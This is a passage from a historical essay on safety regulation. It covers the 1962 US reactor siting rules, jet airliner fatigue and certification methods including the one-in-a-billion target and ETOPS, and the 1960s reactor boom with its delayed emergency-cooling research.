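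- **The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people** had to be at least one and a third times as far away as the edge of that zone.

The 25 rem figure matched the once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose then recommended for radiation workers. The 300 rem thyroid figure had a weaker basis. The Commission's director of biology and medicine told the safeguards committee that no generally accepted limit existed, and Mazuzan and Walker describe the figure as completely arbitrary. A scientist at Oak Ridge argued for 150 rem.

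In *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites*, DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues (1962) published a worked method to go with the rule. They assumed that the fuel melted in a loss-of-coolant accident, that half the iodine reached the containment building, that half of that stuck to surfaces inside, and that the rest leaked out at 0.1% of the building's contents a day. Only about 0.002% of the core's iodine would then escape in the first two hours, whereas the old formula had assumed that half of all the fission products escaped.

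The table compares the two approaches for three early plants. The first distance column uses the committee's 1948 formula, and the 1962 and actual distances are from Mazuzan and Walker.

| Plant | Heat output (megawatts) | Exclusion radius, 1948 formula (miles) | Exclusion radius, 1962 method (miles) | Actual radius (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elk River | 58 | 2.4 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Indian Point | 585 | 7.6 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
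| Dresden | 630 | 7.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The new limit on whole-body dose was twelve times stricter than the old one, yet Dresden's required radius shrank from nearly eight miles to half a mile because regulators now assumed that the containment would hold. Indian Point fell short of even the new distance, but regulators accepted it because it had a double containment.

Many of the other assumptions were cautious. DiNunno and colleagues assumed that the wind never changed direction and that the weather did little to disperse the cloud, and they ignored any reduction from sprays or filters inside the building. But they wrote that if the containment failed at the outset, the consequences would be greater by "many orders of magnitude". The rule reduced the danger from a melted core if the building stayed intact. It gave much less protection if the building also failed, although the required distance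 from towns was partly meant for that case.

The rule also did not settle where very large plants could go. In the published method, the required distance to the nearest town grows with the two-thirds power of the reactor's output, because of how the cloud thins with distance. Dresden needed 9.9 miles, so a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would need about 28. Sprays or filters that removed nine tenths of the escaping iodine would cut that to about six miles, provided no other kind of dose then set the limit. The rule invited applicants to argue for such credit. A utility that wanted a large plant near a city therefore had to convince the Commission that this equipment would work, and that the containment would hold, in reactors several times larger than any then in operation.

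## Jet airliners, metal fatigue and numerical safety targets, 1944–1988

World airline traffic grew nearly fourteenfold between 1950 and 1970, while jets replaced propeller aircraft on most long routes. An international safety treaty already existed when this growth began, but designers worked out most of the engineering methods that made jets reliable as traffic grew, often after a crash. Unlike reactor designers, they could learn from large numbers of real flights. By the 1960s, however, regulators wanted some failures to be so rare that no practical amount of test flying could confirm that an aircraft met the requirement.

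### A treaty before the boom

In November 1944, delegates from 54 countries met in Chicago to plan postwar civil aviation. They could not agree on which airlines could fly which routes and left most of that to later deals between pairs of governments, but they had less trouble agreeing on safety. The Convention on International Civil Aviation, which 52 countries signed on 7 December, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to write common standards for airworthiness, pilot licences, air traffic control and accident investigation. ICAO began permanent work in April 1947.

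Under the convention, the country that registers an aircraft issues its airworthiness certificate. Other members must accept the certificate if it meets ICAO's minimum standards, so an airline does not need a new one for each country it flies to. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline, and a government that departs from a standard only has to notify ICAO of the difference.

Airlines worldwide carried only about 9 million passengers in 1945, so these rules came before mass air travel. They also meant that if one country made a mistake in certifying an aircraft, the aircraft could still fly in other countries.

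### What the Comet's tests missed

Britain's de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. It cruised at up to 40,000 feet, where passengers need a pressurised cabin. On every flight, the cabin's metal skin stretched slightly as the cabin was pressurised and shrank back on the way down. Metal that easily bears a load once can crack after bearing it thousands of times, a process engineers call fatigue.

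British certification focused on whether the cabin could withstand one large load. The rules required it to survive twice its working pressure, and de Havilland designed for two and a half times. The company's engineers thought a cabin that strong would not crack from fatigue during an aircraft's working life. In 1953 they checked this by repeatedly pressurising a section of cabin, which lasted about 18,000 cycles, far more than any Comet had flown.

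Three Comets broke up in flight within a year, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*. The first broke up in a thunder squall near Calcutta in May 1953, killing 43 people, and the court of inquiry blamed the gusts or the pilot's handling. The second broke up near Elba in January 1954, killing 35. The airline, BOAC, stopped flying its Comets, made dozens of modifications without knowing the cause, and resumed service on 23 March. Sixteen days later the third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, and Britain withdrew the Comet's certificate.

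According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, salvage crews had raised 70% of the Elba aircraft by the end of August 1954. Their search was the first to use underwater television cameras. Meanwhile, government engineers at Farnborough had put a complete Comet fuselage in a tank of water. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin that failed in the tank would tear rather than explode, and the engineers could see where the crack had started.

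Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* describes the test, in which pumps raised the pressure in the cabin to 8¼ pounds per square inch, as in flight at 40,000 feet, while jacks flexed the wings as rough air would. Each five-minute cycle simulated a three-hour flight. The skin near a window failed after the equivalent of 9,000 hours, or about 3,000 flights. That total includes about 1,200 flights the aircraft had actually made before it went into the tank.

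The section that de Havilland tested in 1953 had lasted six times as long because the company had already used it for strength tests. The high pressure in those tests had permanently stretched the metal at the points where cracks tend to start. When the pressure was released, the surrounding metal squeezed those points, which slowed later cracking. The cabins of Comets in service had never been exposed to such high pressure.

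The Elba aircraft's cabin failed after about 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft's after about 900, while a third cabin of the same design lasted about 3,000. Even a realistic test on one aircraft would have overestimated the life of the weakest cabin by a factor of three.

Investigators traced the break in the Elba aircraft to the corner of a roof opening for a radio aerial, though popular accounts, including Plane & Pilot's *The Mystery*, put much of the blame on squarish windows. Stress builds up at the corners of any such opening, so rounder passenger windows alone would not have made the cabin safe.

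### Structures that survive a crack

According to the University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft*, the Comet losses led manufacturers to test whole aircraft for fatigue as well as components. Designers also became less willing to rely on predicting when a part would crack. The older approach, called safe life, was to estimate a part's life, divide it by a safety factor and retire the part at that age. The alternative was a fail-safe structure, which can lose one part and still carry the load until someone finds the damage. In a pressurised cabin, for example, straps or frames behind the skin can stop a crack before it runs the length of the fuselage. American rules accepted either approach from 1956.

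De Havilland had built only about twenty of the first Comets, and jet travel did not grow quickly until the Boeing 707 entered service in October 1958. The industry therefore learned about cabin fatigue before most of the growth in jet travel, but only after two crashes had killed 56 people.

Fail-safe design had a weakness too, because a damaged structure is safe only as long as its remaining parts last. In 1977 a Boeing 707 freighter lost half of its tailplane near Lusaka, Zambia, and all six people on board died. The tailplane had a fail-safe design, but inspectors had missed a fatigue crack in it, and the backup structure eventually failed. The following year the FAA changed its rules to require damage tolerance in new designs, which means calculating how fast cracks grow and scheduling inspections to find them in time.

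Older aircraft remained a problem. In April 1988 part of the cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that had made almost 90,000 flights, and a flight attendant died. Many small cracks at neighbouring rivets had joined up. The designers had expected the structure to limit the damage from a single crack, but had not allowed for dozens in a row.

### A collision, a new agency and an independent investigator

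On 30 June 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on the two aircraft. Both had left Los Angeles that morning and were flying at about 21,000 feet. Controllers did not separate aircraft in that airspace, so the pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other.

Controllers had little radar to track aircraft between cities, and civil and military authorities managed their traffic separately. In the spring of 1958 two airliners collided with military jets, one near Las Vegas and the other over Maryland, and 61 people died. Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act that August, creating the FAA (then the Federal Aviation Agency) and putting it in charge of the airspace for both civil and military aircraft. The agency extended radar coverage and gradually required high-flying aircraft to follow controllers' instructions.

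Collisions did not stop at once. In December 1960 two airliners collided over New York while both were under air traffic control, and 134 people died in the air and on the ground.

The 1958 act also transferred the power to write safety rules from the Civil Aeronautics Board to the FAA, but left accident investigation with the board. Investigators no longer belonged to the agency that wrote the safety rules or ran the airways, although the board still regulated airlines' routes and fares. In 1967 the new National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took over investigations. It was supposed to make its own decisions, but it depended on the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA, for its administration.

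Congress ended that arrangement in a 1974 law, which declared that the investigating agency had to be "totally separate and independent" from the rest of government. The FAA both certified aircraft and ran air traffic control, which created the same conflict of interest that had cast doubt on crash inquiries in the 1930s. The NTSB left the department in April 1975, 35 years after President Roosevelt abolished the first separate investigating board. It can only recommend changes, and the FAA may refuse them.

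### One failure in a billion hours

Jets also had more automatic equipment than earlier airliners, and many combinations of failures could cause a crash. Regulators needed a way to decide which combinations were unlikely enough to accept. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces their method to the 1960s British standard for Concorde, the supersonic airliner.

British officials started from a record of about one severe accident per million flight hours. They estimated that failures in aircraft systems, such as controls, hydraulics and electrical power, caused about a tenth of these accidents. A new design should therefore have no more than one such system-caused accident in ten million hours.

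That limit covers all the systems together, so nobody could say whether an aircraft met it until engineers had analysed every system. European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, gives the same reasoning and points out the same difficulty. The British solution was to assume that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, and to give each an equal share:

(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 10) × (1 ÷ 100) = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000

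Each condition may therefore occur no more than once in a billion flight hours on average, a limit usually written as 10⁻⁹ per hour. In 1982 the FAA adopted essentially the same method as the British, and it still uses this limit.

The FAA states that the figure is not an accident-rate goal, though it is easy to mistake for a promise about how often airliners will crash. It does not cover pilots' mistakes, because the agency does not think analysts can put reliable numbers on them. A manufacturer also cannot use it to justify a part whose failure alone would destroy the aircraft, because the general rule forbids such a part however reliable it is. If experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can happen, a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough to win approval.

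The assumed 100 conditions are also only a round number. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each at the limit, would have one catastrophic system failure per million hours, which equals the original estimate for accidents from all causes. In practice many conditions are well below the limit, and the FAA defends keeping the figure on the grounds that aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record. Concorde's own record is too short to serve as evidence, because only 14 entered airline service and they flew less than a million hours in total.

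### Why nobody can test for it

A billion hours is about 114,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours, and airlines would retire the design before then.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated how long flight software would have to be tested to measure its failure rate. They used a requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the regulators' limit. Ten copies running continuously would take about 114,000 years on average to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. One failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

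Programmers fix the faults they find, so a program should become more reliable during testing. Butler and Finelli examined whether analysts could use this trend to predict very low failure rates. In an earlier experiment, one program had failed on 98% of inputs at the first stage they considered, and on less than 0.1% after programmers had removed a few more bugs. If the improvement continued at the same pace, the program would meet the requirement once programmers had removed 23 bugs. But the remaining bugs would appear more and more rarely, and testing ten inputs a second, programmers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd. The equivalent figures for five other programs ran from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

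Faster testing helps only if a system receives inputs slowly. A flight control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so it has little idle time for a tester to skip.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from probability theory. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is only about even. Combining evidence from testing, the program's structure and good engineering practice can support a stronger claim, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it still fell well short of showing a one-in-a-billion chance of failure.

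### What regulators use instead

Redundancy can make the calculated risk of total failure very low. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of both systems failing in the same hour is one in ten billion. But if 1% of failures disable both systems at once, the chance rises to about one in ten million, a thousand times higher. The result depends much more on how independent the systems are than on how reliable each one is.

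In August 1985 a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 lost all four hydraulic systems at once and crashed, killing 520 people. Seven years earlier, a repair crew had badly repaired the bulkhead at the rear of the pressurised cabin. Fatigue cracks spread through the repair until the bulkhead burst, and the escaping air destroyed most of the tail fin and the nearby hydraulic lines. Engineers could not have predicted this from the failure rates of the individual hydraulic systems, because the same burst disabled all four.

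The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) therefore lists fail-safe techniques beyond spare equipment, including physical separation, warnings to the crew, parts that mechanics can check, and designs that limit the damage when something breaks. Engineers work out what happens if each part fails, and they work back from each possible disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The FAA also warns against relying too much on a clean record, because evidence that a single catastrophic failure has not yet happened "may be extensive, but it can never be enough".

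Software needs different treatment because it does not wear out. Two computers running the same faulty program can produce the same error at the same moment, and Butler and Finelli doubted that even separately written programs fail independently. According to the 1988 guidance, nobody can tell how many errors remain in a finished program. The guidance refers manufacturers to DO-178A, an industry standard that covers how to write, check and document software but does not measure the resulting failure rate. Its requirements are stricter for functions whose failure would be more serious.

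*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no commercial airliner has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the DO-178 standards. This claim excludes crashes in which the software correctly followed a dangerous specification, as happened in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

Service experience fills some of the gap. Most new airliners reuse ideas from older ones, and airworthiness directives apply the lessons of one failure to every aircraft of the same type. The sociologist John Downer attributes airliner reliability mostly to this slow accumulation of experience.

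### Two engines over the ocean

Twin-engine flights across oceans are aviation's clearest example of staged approval, which means permission to expand in steps, each depending on the reliability shown in the previous one. The FAA calls the approval programme ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes.

If one engine of a twin-engine aircraft fails, the aircraft has to reach an airport on the remaining engine. From 1936, American rules required suitable landing fields every 100 miles along a route. By the jet era, twin-engine aircraft had to stay within 60 minutes' flying time, on one engine, of an adequate airport. This kept them off the direct Atlantic routes. The first exceptions, in 1977, allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean.

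Jet engines had become much more reliable than the piston engines in use when the original rule was written. By the 1980s new twins could fly as far as many older aircraft with three or four engines, and airlines wanted to fly them to Europe. In June 1985 the FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* set out how an airline could get approval to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport. The combination of aircraft and engine normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service worldwide, and the airline needed a year's experience with it. FAA specialists reviewed every significant engine failure and its remedy. They had to find that the chance of losing both engines from independent causes was no more than one in 100 million per hour.

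In December 1988 the FAA raised the maximum to 180 minutes. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes the conditions in force from then on, which included numerical limits on how often engines could shut down in flight.

| Maximum time from an airport | First allowed | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | Standing rule | No ETOPS limit | No ETOPS minimum |
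| 75 minutes | 1977, Caribbean | No fixed limit | No minimum |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | About 0.05 (from 1988) | 12 months with the same aircraft and engines |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 12 months of 120-minute operations |

A rate of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours is one shutdown in 20,000 engine-hours, and 0.02 is one in 50,000. A manufacturer whose engines met only the 0.05 limit also had to show that planned corrections would lower the rate to 0.02.

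A simplified calculation shows why a longer diversion needs a better engine. Suppose that engines fail independently at a rate of λ per hour, and that the aircraft is always T hours from an airport. For each hour of flight, the chance that one engine fails and the other then fails before landing is about:

2 × λ² × T

The formula includes a factor of 2 because either engine can fail first. At the 0.05 rate and two hours from an airport, it gives one in 100 million, the same as the FAA's 1985 limit. Three hours at that rate would exceed the limit, at one in 67 million. At the 0.02 rate, three hours gives about one in 420 million. The longer flights were safer by this measure because the formula squares the engine rate but not the time.

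Engine shutdowns are common enough to count, unlike failures that happen once in a billion hours. They are precursors, minor events that share causes with serious accidents and can warn of them. In 250,000 engine-hours, the FAA would expect 12 or 13 shutdowns at the first rate and five at the second. Five is a small sample, which is one reason to require another year of operation before the next step. The agency kept monitoring the worldwide rate after approval and could withdraw permission if it became too high.

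The formula fails if one cause stops both engines. In 1983 mechanics left the same oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines TriStar. All three stopped over the sea near Miami, and the crew landed only because they restarted one. ETOPS maintenance programmes therefore include special precautions for work on both engines of a twin. Other rules covered dangers unrelated to the engines. For example, the aircraft needed at least three independent electrical power sources, and its system for suppressing cargo fires had to last for the whole diversion plus 15 minutes.

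Twin-engine airliners made fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. The engine shutdown rate fell by more than half over the same period, according to the FAA. The programme gave manufacturers and airlines a commercial reason to investigate every shutdown, because a better record allowed more direct routes, though engines might have improved anyway, as they had before 1985.

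An advisory group of airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and regulators later concluded that at 0.01 engine shutdowns per 1,000 hours, independent engine failures no longer justified limiting how far twin-engine aircraft could fly from an airport. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) accepted this but still advised these aircraft to stay within 180 minutes of an airport where possible, because fires and medical emergencies also force aircraft to land.

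By then the FAA had created an alternative to the original steps, called "early ETOPS", for the Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995. It allowed a manufacturer to win approval for a new aircraft before it had carried any passengers. Boeing had to put the aircraft through extensive ground and flight tests and show that it had removed the faults that caused shutdowns and diversions in earlier designs. The FAA could accept this substitute partly because ten years of ETOPS flights had shown which faults to look for.

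## Reactor orders outrun safety research, 1963–1975

In the 1960s, American reactor builders sold plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts of electricity when operating experience was limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less. They had no record comparable to the ten years of flights that supported the Boeing 777's early approval.

The siting rule of 1962 relied on the containment holding after the fuel had melted. By 1966 the government's advisers doubted that it would hold in the large plants then being ordered, and from then on public safety depended mainly on emergency cooling. Researchers first tested emergency cooling in a working reactor in December 1978, when about 70 commercial reactors were already operating in the United States.

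### Selling reactors at a loss

In 1963 General Electric, which had gone two years without a nuclear order, offered Jersey Central Power and Light a complete 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. General Electric would build everything and obtain the permits. Such contracts became known as "turnkey" because, in theory, the utility only had to turn a key to start the plant. Walker reports that General Electric expected to lose money but hoped to convince utilities that nuclear power could compete with coal.

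Jersey Central published estimates that the reactor would produce power more cheaply than coal, and Glenn Seaborg, the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman, told President Johnson that this was an "economic breakthrough". Philip Sporn, a former head of one of the largest power companies, disagreed. He pointed out that General Electric had extrapolated its price rather than basing it on experience, and that its rivalry with Westinghouse had pushed the bid down.

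Westinghouse copied the offer, and the two companies sold twelve turnkey plants in the next three years. They lost hundreds of millions of dollars on the plants and stopped selling them in 1966, but by then utilities were convinced. Nuclear plants made up 17% of the generating capacity that utilities ordered in 1965. In what Sporn called the "great bandwagon market", the share rose to 36% in 1966, when utilities ordered 20 reactors, and to 49% in 1967, when they ordered 31.

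Utilities had reasons besides cheap contracts to order reactors. Coal plants faced criticism for polluting the air. Utilities were also linking their networks, so a company could build a very large plant and sell the surplus power to its neighbours. Large plants were expected to produce cheaper power because many costs, such as the site and the control room, do not double when output doubles. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company in coal country, ordered two reactors of 1,065 megawatts each.

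Manufacturers had been scaling up coal plants by calculation since the early 1950s, and they used the same method of extrapolation to design reactors, with large margins for error. Oyster Creek began commercial operation in 1969, six years after it was ordered. In that time, the Commission had issued construction permits for 38 larger plants, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. Lessons from operating Oyster Creek would come too late to influence the basic design of those plants.

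By then, scaling up plants was causing trouble even with coal. One utility executive had hoped the huge new coal units would run like the old ones, and complained that "they sure as hell don't". An unreliable coal plant mostly costs its owner money, but an error in scaling up a reactor could also endanger people living nearby.

The Commission accepted that experience was lacking. Until the end of 1970 it licensed these plants under the part of the 1954 act meant for research reactors, because it could not yet make the legal finding that nuclear power had "practical value". Utilities liked the arrangement because it spared them an antitrust review.

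### The pressure vessel letter

A reactor's decay heat rises in proportion to its power. The first Dresden plant, which produced 630 megawatts of heat, would give off about 44 megawatts just after shutdown and 9 after an hour. For a plant producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, or about 1,000 of electricity, the figures are 210 and 45. Manufacturers did not enlarge containment buildings to match, so an accident would release more heat and steam relative to the building's volume, leaving less margin before the pressure became too high.

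The safeguards committee first worried about the pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds the fuel and its cooling water. Engineers had considered a burst vessel too unlikely to design for. If one burst, the water could drain away and the safety equipment could fail. The vessel's lid might also fly off and break through the containment.

David Okrent, a physicist on the committee, raised this in 1965 when Commonwealth Edison applied to build a second Dresden plant. At 715 megawatts, it would be larger than any the Commission had licensed. A General Electric representative suggested that the containment could survive a partial break in the vessel but not a complete one.

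The committee still approved the plant, which was well away from large cities. On 24 November 1965 it wrote to Seaborg that it considered a major vessel failure very unlikely but wanted better inspection during manufacture and operation. For large reactors near cities, it recommended designs that would keep the core cool after a rupture and stop flying debris from piercing the containment.

The Commission released the letter with a statement stressing that it already judged the safety of each plant in detail. Manufacturers were angrier, and one anonymous industry representative complained that companies always had to prove their case while the committee could "just think, opine". A spokesman for Babcock & Wilcox, which made vessels, thought the chance of a massive failure had fallen to zero.

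The letter nevertheless led the Commission to publish detailed guidelines in 1967 on how to make, test and inspect vessels. The engineering society responsible for the industry's code objected to the guidelines but later adopted many of them. By July 1968 the committee was satisfied with progress on manufacture and inspection, but had seen much less progress on designs that could survive a rupture.

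### The China syndrome

In the summer of 1966 the committee reviewed a third Dresden plant, identical to the second, and a second plant at Indian Point, near New York City, three times the size of the first. Members expected little difficulty with Dresden because the Commission had already approved the same design, but then they asked what would happen if the core melted.

Neither manufacturer had a satisfactory answer. Molten fuel could melt through the reactor vessel and the containment floor, which engineers called the "China syndrome" after the joke that the fuel was heading through the earth to China. The fuel might also release gases that could explode and break the containment.

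Westinghouse proposed a water-cooled "core catcher" under the Indian Point reactor vessel to solidify any fuel that melted through it, but did not claim it was a proven safeguard. Both companies relied mainly on preventing a meltdown and agreed to add more emergency cooling.

The committee again approved the plants and drafted another letter, this time calling for better emergency cooling and for designs that could withstand a melted core if the cooling failed. It hoped engineers could develop them within two years. When the commissioners saw the draft, they asked the committee to hold it back, partly because Indian Point already faced public opposition. Seaborg offered a task force instead. Some members protested that they had approved the plants only on the understanding that the letter would go out, but the committee agreed to wait.

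That October, two of the 103 fuel assemblies partly melted in a much smaller reactor, the fast breeder at Lagoona Beach. The safeguards committee had questioned this reactor in 1956, but it had since received its licence. Two pieces of zirconium sheet, which designers had added as a safety feature to spread out molten fuel, broke loose and blocked the coolant. The accident did no serious harm outside the plant, and the reactor was too different from water-cooled ones for the accident to resolve any questions about them.

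William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory chaired the task force. Six of its other members came from industry and five from laboratories and institutes that the Commission funded. Ergen warned that this membership might make the group's conclusions too optimistic. In October 1967 the group reported that if emergency cooling failed and much of the core melted, nobody could be certain the containment would hold. It judged existing cooling systems good enough to prevent such a meltdown, and recommended only a small effort on designs for coping with a melted core.

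The Commission published the report with a press release that left out the report's findings. The Commission's staff thought the task force was too confident, because existing tests did not adequately cover how emergency cooling would perform in an accident.

General Electric had pushed for this emphasis on cooling. It wanted to make emergency cooling so reliable that designers could relax the requirements for containment (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The Commission refused, arguing that a second barrier was valuable because it worked differently from the first. But it softened its draft design criteria. The 1965 version required containment to survive even if emergency cooling failed completely, while the 1967 version required only a "substantial margin".

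Alvin Weinberg, Oak Ridge's director, thought the debate had changed the basis of reactor safety. Until then, regulators could argue that even the worst accident would harm nobody outside the plant, because the containment would hold. Now they had to accept that containment could fail and argue that this was extremely unlikely. That made the reliability of emergency cooling the main question, and there was very little evidence about it.

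### The test that kept moving

The Commission had planned a suitable experiment before the boom began. The Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT, was a reactor at the government's test site in Idaho that produced 50 megawatts of heat, about a sixtieth as much as a large commercial plant. Researchers originally planned to break an 18-inch cooling pipe, withhold the emergency cooling and let the core melt, to measure how much radioactive material escaped. In 1963 the Commission hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965. Construction began in October 1964, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

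| Date of estimate | Purpose of the main test | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| January 1964 | Let the core melt | Winter 1968 |
| July 1965 | Let the core melt | April 1969 |
| 1967 | Test emergency cooling | 1971 |
| Early 1970 | Test emergency cooling | Late 1974 |
| Actual date | Test emergency cooling | 9 December 1978 |

Some of the delay had good reasons. Commercial plants switched from steel to zirconium alloy for the tubes that hold the fuel, so in 1965 the designers changed LOFT's fuel to match. After the China syndrome debate, the Commission decided that testing whether emergency cooling worked was more important than watching a core melt. The redesign almost stopped construction for two years.

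The other causes were avoidable. The Commission thought Phillips Petroleum, the contractor, was managing the project badly. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, insisted on building LOFT to the strict quality standards he wanted for commercial plants. The contractor objected that this would cause long delays and that LOFT was being built to undergo a deliberate accident. Shaw also had to find money for the fast breeder, which the Commission and Congress regarded as the future of nuclear power. Spending on safety research for water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971.

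Industry did not press for more safety research. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry task force on the subject, complained that the programme concentrated on accidents that were very unlikely to happen. He thought sudden, complete pipe breaks were unrealistic "because things don't break that way". Manufacturers also felt that the Commission should pay for research into the questions it raised.

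The government's budget office asked why safety research should cost more when the Commission was already licensing reactors as safe. The Commission replied that it had issued only construction permits, and that many safety questions remained before it could license large numbers of plants to operate. The answer was reasonable, but it meant that the research had to be finished before the plants were completed.

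### Water that never reached the core

While LOFT was under construction, researchers in Idaho ran smaller experiments called semiscale tests. They used an electrically heated model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Four times in November and December 1970, they drained the cooling water from the model and then pumped in emergency water. Steam pressure blocked its path, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break that had drained the system. The researchers reported "little or no cooling".

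The model had a single cooling loop, while commercial reactors had two to four, so in a real plant some water might have reached the core by another route. But nobody's calculations had predicted the failure, and engineers were using similar calculations to show that real systems would work, so the tests cast doubt on those calculations.

Manufacturers believed the zirconium tubes would stay intact up to 2,700°F, but Oak Ridge reported that in the laboratory they became brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F. Brittle tubes could shatter and leave the fuel in a heap that water could not flow through. The tubes could also swell by more than 100%, compared with 60% at most in industry tests, narrowing the channels between them.

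Stephen Hanauer, a senior adviser on the regulatory staff, led an urgent review of emergency cooling. He learned that the Idaho researchers had taken the test equipment apart to build a better version, and that there was no money to put it back together. Eight of the twelve people supporting LOFT in Idaho were about to lose their jobs.

The Commission tried to keep the results quiet, and at first did not tell even the congressional committee that oversaw it. The *Washington Post* published the story on 26 May 1971. Less than four weeks later the Commission issued interim rules, before Hanauer's group had finished its work. The most important were:

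- The fuel tubes could not exceed 2,300°F in a loss-of-coolant accident.
- No more than 1% of the tube material could react with water or steam, since the reaction gives off heat and hydrogen.
- Designers had to assume that any emergency water that arrived while the system was still emptying would miss the core.

Some plants had to cut their power by 2% to 8% to comply. Walker concludes that the Commission acted so quickly mainly for political reasons. Congress was about to hold hearings on licensing, and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder reactor.

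The rules did not settle the argument. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had recently begun to campaign on reactor safety, called them vague and demanded a halt to new operating licences. Scientists at Oak Ridge had private doubts about the temperature limit. In December 1971 the licensing board for the second Indian Point plant announced that it did not have enough information about emergency cooling to grant an operating licence.

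To avoid repeating this dispute plant by plant, the Commission held one national hearing, which began in early 1972 and took up 135 days over a year and a half. According to Walker and Wellock, the transcript filled more than 22,000 pages and showed that the Commission's own experts disagreed about the interim rules. Opponents accused the Commission of silencing a staff member who dissented. The final rule lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and made other fairly small changes. The hearing probably hurt the Commission's reputation more than its technical position.

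### The case for licensing while research continued

The regulators had a serious argument for not waiting. Beck pointed out that they had never been able to answer every safety question, and had dealt with the gaps by assuming conditions worse than they expected. For emergency cooling, they assumed that the largest pipe broke completely and instantly, that none of the early emergency water reached the core, and that every fuel rod became as hot as the hottest. A design that passed under those assumptions should have some margin in a real accident.

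Two-step licensing also gave them time, because a plant took several years to build. During construction, researchers could work on the open questions and the Commission could demand changes. It did so at Dresden, where General Electric added cooling equipment to the second plant after the debate over the third. If doubts remained when a plant was ready, the Commission could limit its power to reduce decay heat.

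Nobody had measured the safety margin. The safeguards committee's executive secretary, Raymond Fraley, wrote in 1967, "Hopefully there is considerable margin but this has yet to be proven." Cautious assumptions help only with problems that have been thought of, and before the semiscale tests engineers had not expected steam to push the cooling water away from the core.

The two-step system also became harder to enforce as plants grew. Refusing to fuel the North Carolina college reactor in 1953 would have cost relatively little, but refusing to let a finished 1,000-megawatt plant operate would have left a utility with an enormous loss and perhaps a region short of electricity. The Indian Point board showed that a refusal was possible, but the Commission responded by moving the question out of individual licensing cases.

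Later evidence favoured the regulators on the narrow question of whether emergency cooling would work. The *Quick look report on LOFT nuclear experiment L2-2* describes LOFT's first nuclear test, which simulated a complete break in a large inlet pipe and met all its objectives. *LOFT results demonstrate resistance of unpressurized PWR fuel to loss-of-coolant accidents* was similarly favourable. LOFT went on to run 38 accident scenarios, including a deliberate fuel melt in July 1985, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

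But none of this evidence existed when the Commission licensed the plants. In 1978, Time reported the critics' complaint that nobody had given an emergency core cooling system a real test in 27 years of atomic power.

### A separate regulator

For years critics had complained that the Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The emergency cooling dispute gave them a strong example, since the Commission had delayed safety research to pay for the breeder reactor and then tried to keep the test results quiet.

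Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, the year it also passed the law making American air crash investigators independent. Reactor development went to a new energy research agency, and regulation went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Safety was one motive for the split, but President Nixon had also asked, after the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, for an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster. The Atomic Energy Commission had done both jobs for twenty years, during which it issued permits for dozens of large plants.

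### Putting a number on a meltdown

If safety depended on accidents being unlikely, regulators needed to estimate their probability. Earlier attempts had been discouraging. When Brookhaven updated its accident study in 1965, one contractor could show only that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors, that limit would allow up to two major accidents a year. A second estimate put the chance at between one in 100 million and one in 10,000 trillion per reactor per year. The Commission did not publish either estimate.

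Experts also disagreed about the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed. General Electric put it at about one in 400 trillion, while other experts' estimates ranged from one in 100 to one in 10,000. Hanauer called the company's figures "fake probabilities".

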